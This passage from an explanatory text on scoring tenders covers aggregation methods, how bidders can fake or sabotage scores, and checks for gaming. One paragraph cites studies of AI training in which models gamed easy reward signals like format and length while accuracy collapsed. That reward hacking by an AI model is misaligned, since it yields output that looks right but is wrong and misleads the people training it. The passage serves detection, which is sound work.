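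Wierzbicki and colleagues use a softer limit that keeps some of this information. For each criterion, the decision-maker sets a *reservation level* (the worst acceptable score) and an *aspiration level* (the score an option should reach). An option gets 3 points out of 10 for a score at the reservation level, 7 at the aspiration level and 10 at the top of the scale, with linear interpolation in between. Its total is the lowest number of points it gets on any criterion plus a small fraction of its average.

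With levels of 50 and 80, and a fraction of 0.4 as in one of their examples, B totals 8.1. By faking one score, A can reach at most 7.4 and C at most 5.8, so B is safe from a single fake without a hard cap. A firm like B but with a quality score of 100 would get 8.5, so the method still rewards excellence. The honest firm with 100, 100 and 60 gets only 7.6 and loses again, because the total depends mostly on the worst result. This also makes the method more open to sabotage than the capped product, since A needs to push B's customer rating down only to 60.

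Wierzbicki and colleagues also suggest setting the two levels from the average, highest and lowest scores of the options. In a tender, a decoy bidder could then move the levels. Wierzbicki and colleagues allow averages over a larger set of data, and it would be better to use data from past tenders.

### Signs of gaming to watch for

The earliest warning is one signal rising alone. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the share of responses that met the easy signal rose first, and then correctness fell. The total score does not give this warning. In the mathematics training that Yuan and colleagues describe, it rose while accuracy collapsed. They explain that early detection matters because once wrong answers with the right format and length become common, few correct ones remain for the training to reinforce, and recovery becomes difficult.

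For the association, the equivalent is a customer rating that climbs from 50 to 96 while the surveyor's score stays at 40. The rise may have an honest cause, such as a new, friendlier receptionist. The association can check with a measure that isn't used in the scoring, for example by telephoning twenty tenants it has picked itself.

Scores that bunch just above a gate are harder to interpret. With a pass mark of 65, many scores of 65 to 67 and few of 62 to 64 may only mean that firms expecting to fail did not bid. Comparing the firms just above the mark with those a little higher is more informative. If 19 firms score 65 to 67 and only 4 score 68 to 70, something is concentrating scores just above the mark. It might be forgery, an inspector who rounds up out of kindness, or firms that stop spending on safety as soon as they pass. A second, unannounced inspection of some of those 19 firms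 would help to separate these explanations, since forged and rounded-up scores should fall and genuine ones should mostly hold. Scores can also bunch at a cap, which is another reason to keep the raw scores.

Leaving out one signal and ranking again shows how much the result depends on that signal. The European Commission's handbook on composite indicators (indices that combine many measures into one number) lists this among its checks for uncertainty. The table shows this check on the equal-weight sum, first with honest scores and then with C's rating forged to 96.

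| Signal left out | Honest scores (A, B, C) | C's rating forged (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210, 220, 175 | 210, 220, 221 |
| Safety | 120, 150, 90 | 120, 150, 136 |
| Quality | 150, 140, 135 | 150, 140, 181 |
| Rating | 150, 150, 125 | 150, 150, 125 |

The check raises an alarm even when everyone is honest, because A overtakes B when quality is left out. How far the winner falls is more informative. Honest B never drops below second place, whereas C, with its forged rating, falls from first to last when the rating is left out, so the association should check the website first.
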